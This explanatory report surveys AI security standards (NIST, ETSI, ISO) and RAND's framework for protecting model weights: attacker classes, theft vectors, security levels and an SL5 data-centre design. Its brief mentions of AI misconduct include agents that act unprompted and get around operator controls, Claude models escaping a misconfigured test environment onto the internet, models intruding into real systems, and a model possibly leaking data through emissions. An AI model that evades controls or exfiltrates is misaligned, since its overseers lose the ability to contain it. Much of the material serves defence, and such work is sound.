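The December draft gave every subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. Commenters asked how NIST had arrived at the numbers. At the April session, NIST set out four options and preferred to drop the priorities, partly because they could soon be out of date. In an essay for the discussion, NIST (2026) added that the right order depends on how an organisation uses AI and how mature its security is. Severity scores borrowed from another company's threat model have the same weakness. But without the numbers, a small firm with no security team would lose its clearest hint about where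 to start.

NIST also proposed to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters had found ambiguous. The new wording would state only that the drafters had identified no considerations specific to AI. Such considerations may still exist without the drafters knowing of them.

Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. In November, NIST's web page for the project, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Participants at a January workshop had worried about keeping the profile stable over time, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

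More specialised guidance already draws on the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which refers to the framework throughout, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and gets around its operator's controls, and they range from preparation and detection to notifying the government.

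### How an overlay adapts a control

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. It contains more than a thousand, counting enhancements, and American federal agencies have to choose their controls from it. An agency starts with a baseline, a selection of controls that matches the system's FIPS 199 rating. Many controls contain blanks that the organisation fills in.

A control overlay adapts that selection to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that launched the AI overlays in August 2025, defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and extra guidance. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. The outline includes a draft entry for RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning. The table shows that entry beside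 the control's original text, taken from *Risk Assessment*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

| Layer of RA-05 | Content |
|---|---|
| Base text | "Monitor and scan for vulnerabilities in the system and hosted applications" on a schedule, and again whenever somebody reports a new vulnerability that may affect the system |
| Blank for the schedule | "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process" |
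| What the overlay puts in the blank | "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment |
| AI-specific addition | Consider the parts that ordinary scans may overlook, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files |

If the furniture shop scanned its servers every quarter, it could retrain the model three times between scans. Under the overlay, each monthly retraining would probably count as a significant change and call for its own scan.

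But the overlay only partly fills the blank, because the organisation still chooses the regular interval. RA-05 also lets each organisation decide how quickly to repair what it finds, and the outline proposes no deadline. The outline covers 11 controls. It adds discussion to all of them, fills in a blank only for RA-05, and doesn't change the wording of any. So far, the overlay mostly explains how familiar controls apply to AI. That fits the view in NIST's April slides that AI systems will need largely the same controls as any other software.

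An overlay can also add controls that a baseline leaves out. Six of the 11 controls are absent from the moderate baseline, including one that requires developers to do threat modelling. Another, SC-07(10), covers preventing exfiltration and comes closest to addressing weight theft. Its draft text mainly addresses outsiders who extract information by using a deployed model. It suggests that exfiltration may matter less during training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. The outline does not use the word "weights".

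This is reasonable for the two uses NIST had in mind, which are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. It would be a poor guide for a frontier developer, whose weights are valuable from early in training. The outline also assumes that the AI system rates as moderate impact under FIPS 199. Frontier weights would probably rate high for confidentiality, so their developer would need to start from a stricter baseline. NIST plans to revisit the moderate-impact assumption.

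### Five use cases and no finished overlay

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five planned use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The developer overlay matters most for weights, and NIST's project page lists model weights among the components the project should cover. NIST proposed a release order in January that puts the developer volume fourth of five, after an introduction and the volumes on predictive and generative AI. It planned to release drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The project page, updated on 20 October, still offered only the concept paper and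 the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Other groups can also write overlays, and the SL5 Standard provides one for data centres that need the strongest protection.

The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so anyone searching for its guidance now has to try both names. The new term does not refer to any particular level of ability, so a program that sorts job applications is an example of predictive super intelligence in NIST's current vocabulary.

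The list of attacks that the overlays refer to is also changing. For each control, the January outline gives the reference numbers of the attacks it is meant to stop, taken from AI 100-2, the vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December. The overlay writers will presumably have to recheck their references once that edition is final.

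### Europe's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, divided into 72 numbered provisions. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, adopted the standard in December 2025. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and 49 of the 72 provisions contain "shall".

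The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, and a system operator runs it. The furniture shop is both, because it fine-tuned the model it downloaded and runs it to answer email. It therefore has to keep an inventory of its AI assets, analyse the threats to them, and give the agent only the permissions it needs for its job. If the shop finds a threat it cannot fix, it has to tell its users.

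One provision of the ETSI standard applies to training data or weights that could be confidential: "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place." ETSI does not define "proportionate", so a locked-down server and a weight enclave might both qualify. The standard also omits theft from its examples of AI-specific attacks for threat modelling, which are data poisoning and two ways of learning about the training data from a model's behaviour.

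Other provisions would still make theft harder. Developers have to keep development and tuning in separate environments with restricted access. Those who sell access to a model through an interface have to apply controls, such as a limit on the rate of queries, against attacks that come through it. Developers also have to publish digital fingerprints of any model components they share, which the shop would need in order to check its download.

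National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Adoption did not make the standard law. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation as the basis for the standard, and the standards written for the EU AI Act are a separate project.

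### The documents side by side

| Document | Issuer | Can a company be certified? | Does it name weights? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | No | No | Published in 2023, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | No, it is guidance | No specific requirement | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Yes | No specific requirement | Published in 2023 |
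| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | No | Includes models in the inventory of assets | Preliminary draft |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | NIST | No separate certificate | In the project's description, but not in the January outline | One outline, no finished overlay |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Assessors can test against it with a companion specification, TS 104 216 | Yes, in one provision | Adopted in December 2025 |

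### Does a certified process make a system secure?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table that offers companies an established certificate, but the certificate covers a management system. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses its risks, records its decisions and reviews them every year, even if the weights are stored on a badly protected server. The furniture shop could record that its agent can read every customer's orders, have a manager accept the risk, and keep its paperwork in order, yet remain just as vulnerable to an attack emailed by a stranger.

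Defenders of management standards have a good answer to part of this objection, which is that a test describes a system on one day, and AI systems change quickly. A certificate issued before the shop adopted monthly retraining would not cover the risk that retraining adds. A company that reviews its threats after each change has a chance of noticing it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If continuous monitoring and updating is the right model for AI security, an organisation's ability to keep finding and fixing weaknesses is worth certifying in its own right.

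Assessors can also examine products, services, processes, management systems or organisations, according to a review of conformity assessment for AI published by BSI, the British standards body. A buyer can ask for an assessment of a particular system, and the Pentagon's certification of its contractors looks at specific safeguards. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is designed to combine the two approaches by repeating the assessment over time. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026), it is meant particularly for systems that change.

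There is little direct evidence on whether following these standards prevents breaches. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, and NIST's profile and overlays are still unfinished, so nobody has had long to compare companies that follow them with companies that do not. Even a large difference in breach rates would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

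In an experiment by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the nearest thing to a test of the objection, every threat-modelling method missed more than half of the OWASP risks present. The result favours the objection because an auditor who checked only that the firm had done threat modelling would have accepted any of the methods. A certificate is better evidence when the auditor also checks what the process found and whether the controls work.

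The harder problem is that these documents let a company decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Even EN 304 223, the most specific of them, has operators consider cost and choose controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This works well enough for the shop, but less well for a frontier developer, because its model could be used to harm people outside the company if stolen. None of the documents in the table specifies how capable an attacker a developer's defences must withstand, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

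## Who could steal model weights, and what would stop them?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* begins with how capable an attacker the defences must withstand, a question those standards leave open. The researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, listed the ways to steal weights, and estimated which classes could manage each one. They then matched a set of protections to each class. They worried that two companies could both call their security robust but mean entirely different things.

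The terms RAND introduced in 2024 are still in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, for example, applies the same five classes of attacker to research know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. They describe single operations, because the same intelligence service may put a small team on one target and a thousand people on another.

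| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, and better hackers who try many targets at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
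| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
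| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it. The classes mark points on a continuous scale, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

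The OC3 category includes both a criminal syndicate with tools and time but no way into the building, and a resentful senior researcher with a staff pass but perhaps no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a company that wants to stop both has to pay for both sets.

The budgets for the two highest classes can make attacks look more expensive than they are, because a state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it for very little. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It also cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

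### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It counts something as an attack vector only if it directly helps an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or take them. The list therefore leaves out poisoned training data, even though poisoning can do serious damage.

| Category | Vectors | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploit flaws in software, including zero-days, which the software's maker has not yet found or fixed |
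| Compromising credentials | 4 | Trick staff into revealing passwords, or turn a minor account into a powerful one |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Break the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Find a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Send a prompt that makes the server run code, or reconstruct a model from its answers |
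| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tap a line, or read the signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Plant a device, slip past the guards or break in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tamper with equipment, software or services that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribe or blackmail an employee, or get a spy hired |

RAND looked for a real case of each attack vector and found one for the vast majority. It included some newer vectors, mostly AI-specific ones, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely. It added a few others because several experts attested to attacks that have never become public. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

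The number of attack vectors depends on how finely one divides them, and it matters less than their variety. Many are separate routes to the same file, so spending on one category does not make up for neglecting another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights because a researcher left a copy on a test server.

### Scoring each attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government national security staff, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such companies. More than half had ties to the firms that would have to pay for the protections, but they were also the people most likely to know how those firms handle weights.

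The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These scores avoid part of the problem with the furniture shop's ordinal scores because each corresponds to a stated probability range.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, plus any particular defence the attack is aimed at, and that the attacker is the member of the class best suited to the attack. They also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the attack, so an armed break-in scores low partly because few people would risk one.

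Counting the entries in RAND's table shows how quickly the options grow.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with a score above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Vectors with a score of 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The biggest jump in scores is from OC2 (skilled lone hackers) to OC3 (criminal syndicates and insiders). Bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4, and attacks through suppliers rise from 2 to 4. A company that has prepared only for skilled lone hackers is ready for about half of what a criminal syndicate or an insider could try.

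RAND's text says that eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table contains nine:

- deliberate backdoors in the products or protocols that control access
- model extraction, which means recovering the weights by querying the model
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from such things as a machine's electrical emissions
- evading a building's access controls
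- breaking into protective hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing a spy among job applicants
- using leverage over the company as a whole
- a military takeover

Military takeover is the only one of these attacks that still scores 1 for OC4, which may explain the difference in the count. RAND suspects that many companies have never thought about these attacks, because defending against criminals doesn't require it.

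### Small chances add up

RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but a 20% chance is not negligible, and even a 5% chance becomes serious over many attempts, as with the malicious emails to the furniture shop. Suppose 20 groups each attempt the same kind of attack, each has a 5% chance, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

At the top of the band, where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A valuable model will attract more than one attacker, so a developer has to consider how many operations it will face as well as how capable each one is.

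Real attempts are not fully independent. If 20 groups rely on the same flaw and the company has fixed it, all 20 fail. A company that notices the third attempt may also close the route before the fourth.

The scores can also overstate the chance of theft, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. An attacker who needs three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, completes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The scores are useful for deciding which attacks belong in a threat model, but they don't measure how likely a company is to lose its weights.

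### From attack to defence

RAND used the scores to assign each protection to one of its five security levels. A protection that blocks a particular vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector.

Tricking staff into revealing passwords already scores 3 for OC1, so SL1 includes a second login check. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a programme to detect insider threats starts at SL3. Placing a spy among job applicants becomes feasible only at OC4, so SL4 adds a more advanced insider programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion with the experts, partly because a good system needs backup defences in case one fails.

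Each level is defined by the kind of attack a system can probably stop. An SL3 system, for example, can probably stop OC3 attacks. Each level also has a benchmark, which is RAND's 2024 estimate of the minimum measures needed to reach it. RAND says the benchmarks are guidance, not a standard for certification.

### What each level adds

**SL1** is what a competent technology company does anyway. Staff get only the permissions they need and log in with more than a password, and the company installs updates reasonably often and records who opened what. A company can get much of this by using a modern cloud provider. RAND advises firms at this level to buy ordinary security products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

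**SL2** applies the same basics everywhere and adds protections specific to the weights. They may be stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company encrypts them whenever it moves them. It gathers all copies onto a small number of monitored systems, which RAND calls critical because most later protections depend on it. A company cannot protect copies it does not know about. SL2 also brings in outside testers, who try to break in and report what they find. However, SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, who are among the biggest dangers to a system at this level.

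At **SL3** the company assumes that the attacker already has some undetected access. It mainly tries to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could try to get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Authorised staff can no longer open the weight file directly. They work through a hardened interface, a small, simple program that lets them run or study the model but makes it hard to copy the weights. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also starts an insider-threat programme, sets traps for intruders, and checks its suppliers, down to the makers of its air conditioners. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights, so that one failure does not expose them.

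The same measures help against outsiders, because somebody who steals an engineer's login looks just like the engineer, and a second approver can stop either of them.

**SL4** is meant to stop attackers with state resources, who may hold a stock of zero-days and know techniques that the public will not learn about for years. Software protections are no longer enough at the most important points, so the company builds the critical limits into hardware. It isolates the machines that store the weights, gives every outside connection its own specialised hardware, and uses confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running. The number of independent security layers rises to four. The company also vets investors and gives the security team the power to refuse compromises that other departments want. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience noticeably more than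 the lower levels do.

The case of an engineer bribed by a gang shows how the security levels differ. At SL1, the engineer can copy the weight file because their job gives them access to it. At SL2, records may reveal who took the file, but perhaps only after the theft. At SL3, the engineer never handles the file and needs a colleague's approval for anything unusual, so the gang has to bribe a second person or find a flaw in the interface. At SL4, even if a foreign intelligence service supplies the flaw, the engineer must still get past hardware limits to copy the whole file.

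A developer needs to consider these protections in five settings: training, research, its own internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. The last is particularly difficult because the developer depends on the other organisation's staff. For example, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model Miqu.

RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next. But a company that must move up several levels in a few years should start early on the measures that take longest, such as changes to how it builds data centres. RAND considered SL5, the level meant to stop attacks by the strongest states, out of reach in 2024.

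### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, while some wanted SL3 a little stricter and others a little looser. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The experts gave similar scores for ordinary digital attacks, partly because criminal hacking leaves a long public record. Their scores varied widely for spying, physical entry and supply chains, and especially for side-channel attacks and how many attackers have large numbers of zero-days. Many of the national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, counting only published cases will underestimate states. But outsiders cannot check the secret cases, and officials who have spent their careers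 working on them may overestimate the threat. RAND leans towards caution and warns that its scores may be too low.

Each score is also less certain than it looks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. It also discarded any claim that known cases contradicted. The low scores for OC1 and OC2 and the high scores for common attacks are probably the most reliable, while the OC5 scores are closer to informed judgement.

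Experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted that a model cannot be secure unless that number is cut to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND points out that a hardened interface makes restricting access easier, because researchers can keep working with the model without being able to copy the weights. The experts also argued heatedly over limits on how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

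They strongly agreed that a company needs modern, well-run basic infrastructure before it can do anything more advanced, and that confidential computing was the most promising next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Most also said they did not know how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

### Do the 2024 scores still hold?

RAND warned that its scores described the present and could change. It marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark zero-day discovery, which it scored 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Those scores are based on the idea that finding an unknown flaw takes rare skill, but AI models now have a good deal of that skill.

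Some of the evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the security firm of Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's report. Irregular tested whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". The best human specialists may therefore still have an edge, but a lone attacker with such a model is no longer limited to their own skills.

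A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, went further and measured whole attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network to date, which has stronger security controls than earlier test networks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers built a threat model, had the security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in, so the two models had to find their own.

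GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Both figures are well within the several days and $1,000 that define OC1.

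Only eight months earlier, the best result was on a much easier network, which AISI describes as small and weakly defended. A full attack on it takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, and AISI recorded it doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what it means for weights:

- **Nobody was defending the network.** A company at SL3 has people and software watching for intruders, and a model that makes a lot of noise might not get far. Carrying terabytes out unnoticed is a further problem.
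- **AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.** An ordinary customer would not have this advantage.
- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** This makes the first stage of the attack look easier than it would have been.

The result is still hard to reconcile with RAND's columns for OC1 and OC2. These groups differ from OC3 mainly in skill, time and staff, and an AI model can provide much of all three. But the 12 vectors that involve physical access or human intelligence still depend mostly on money, people on the spot or the powers of a state. Small groups will therefore most likely move up towards OC3 in digital attacks and stay where they were in the rest.

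Under RAND's own rule, such a change would alter the levels. If the score for individual zero-days rose from 1 to 2 for OC1, defences against them would move down from SL2 to SL1. If OC2 attackers gained access to large numbers of zero-days, which RAND scored at 1, defences against those would move from SL3 to SL2. A company could then keep every measure on its SL2 list and no longer be at SL2, because the level is defined by the attackers it stops. The claim that a company "meets SL2" is therefore ambiguous unless readers know whether the company has implemented the 2024 list or tested itself against current attackers.

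Attackers' tools may also keep improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI tracks the longest security tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold per year. Newer models then beat the projection.

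### What attackers are doing with AI

Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) give some idea of what is happening outside tests. In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of software fixes that companies were issuing, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It partly blamed cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

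The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, which supports RAND's emphasis on basic security measures. Zero-days could still matter, since attackers have little reason to use one against a company that has left its passwords exposed. They would be more likely to need one against frontier developers, which are better defended than most victims.

Safeguards on commercial models delay this kind of use but may not prevent it for long. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI later found a narrower gap but cautioned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the most recent jumps in ability. If the 6-to-10-month gap held, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be freely available some time in 2027.

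Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, but Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the machine it is attacking, but a company that lets an agent rewrite its login system could lock out all its staff.

### Break-ins so far

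Large AI developers have suffered serious intrusions, though most of the public cases involve secrets other than model weights. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and were breached anyway. In Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing emails to access the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. An attacker who can copy source code has already solved several of the problems involved in copying weights, but the weight file is much larger and, in a well-run company, is stored elsewhere.

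In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta intruded into real computer systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet because an outside contractor had misconfigured the test environment. These incidents involved access to other people's systems, not theft of weights, but they show that a developer's security depends on its suppliers. RAND gave attacks through the services a company buys a score of 4 for OC3.

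In April 2026, unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through another contractor. The model had just become the first to complete AISI's 32-step attack, so the wrong user could have done real harm with it. But they had access to the model rather than its weights, which matters because a developer can close an intruder's account but cannot recall a stolen file.

Access to a model can still be a step towards theft. RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that make a server run the attacker's code, with a score of 4 for OC3 and above, and an attacker needs access to send them. Someone with enough access can also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. A developer that discovers an unauthorised user therefore has to close the account, find out what the person asked, and check whether any of the prompts compromised the servers running the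 model.

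## Could a data centre keep weights from the strongest states?

RAND designed SL5, its highest security level, for OC5 attackers. It defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states, so some might still succeed. The 2024 benchmark includes everything in SL1 to SL4 and adds measures that few ordinary companies would consider. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody goes near the weights unsupervised. The model takes the same time over every answer, so a spy can't learn anything from its response times. If staff lose an encryption key, nobody can recover it, because an attacker could use a recovery method to steal keys. The number of independent security layers rises from four to eight.

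RAND thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach this level. Its benchmark lists measures, with little on how they would fit together in a working data centre. A fuller design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation.

### The draft standard and its attacker

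*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is version 0.1 of the Task Force's design. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed does not imply agreement with the whole document. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and leaves the rest to existing rules for high-security systems.

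A working copy of the web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is dated 4 June and has 43 controls. The design in the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* is essentially the March design. The clearest change is in staff vetting.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is RAND's OC5, an operation in which about 1,000 experts work for years with up to $1 billion. They expect it to target a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They argue that at that point the company earns more by using its model to speed up its own research than by using it to answer customers, and they base the whole design on this assumption.

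The Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to run at SL5 today.

### A network with a smaller network inside

The outer part of the design is the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Staff use it to develop, train and run models. It can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.

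The weight enclaves are inside this network and are the only places where machines may access the protected weights. Each enclave is in a single facility, and no network line directly connects two enclaves.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new way of fine-tuning a protected model. She writes her program on the outer network, at a terminal in a secure room. Other people and automated tools test the program, and an authorised person signs it cryptographically. The enclave's machines run only signed programs. Her program then runs beside the weights, and a summary of the results comes back through a low-bandwidth, metered connection. The draft forbids interactive sessions inside the enclave, so a typing mistake could require another round of testing and signing.

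AI models that write and run their own experiments would be far too slow under this procedure. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place them in the outer network, on confined machines with few permissions. The strict rule still applies inside the enclave, but most of the research happens outside it.

An air gap is weaker protection than it sounds, because software, data and spare parts still have to come in. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the attack vectors a defender has to plan for. The enclaves are partly a safeguard in case an attacker crosses the first air gap.

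### Walls and radio waves

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be sealed and shielded. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a colleague in. Phones, cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside. If an alarm sounds, guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond, depending on how staff store the protected material.

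Much of the expense goes on signals that nobody means to send. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend on what it is computing, and a well-equipped spy nearby may be able to read secrets from either. The draft therefore calls for shielded rooms, filtered power and, in the enclaves, shielded cabinets that weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power tenfold, so the cabinet lets through

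1 ÷ 10¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of the power.

Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the cabinets: an advanced model might send messages out by varying its machine's emissions. They have not determined whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. Ordinary data centres fall far short of that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such emissions.

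### Who may go in

The design sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close the job brings a person to the weights.

| Level | What the job-holder accepts |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives an interview, as do referees, and announces travel |
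| SenL-5 | Also accepts close monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Taken literally, the escort rule would require a researcher at SenL-4 to have a SenL-5 colleague beside her all day, because every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a secure area. The company would have to either give a great many people the highest clearance, which would weaken that clearance, or have its most trusted staff spend much of their time supervising.

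### Suppliers and incoming data

A company cannot guard a chip while another company is making it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every other protection on it. They ask companies to keep a list of suppliers ranked by how critical each one is, to write security duties into contracts, and to make each supplier pass those duties on to its subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, engineers test a sample to confirm, for example, that the chips reject unsigned software. They also inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards.

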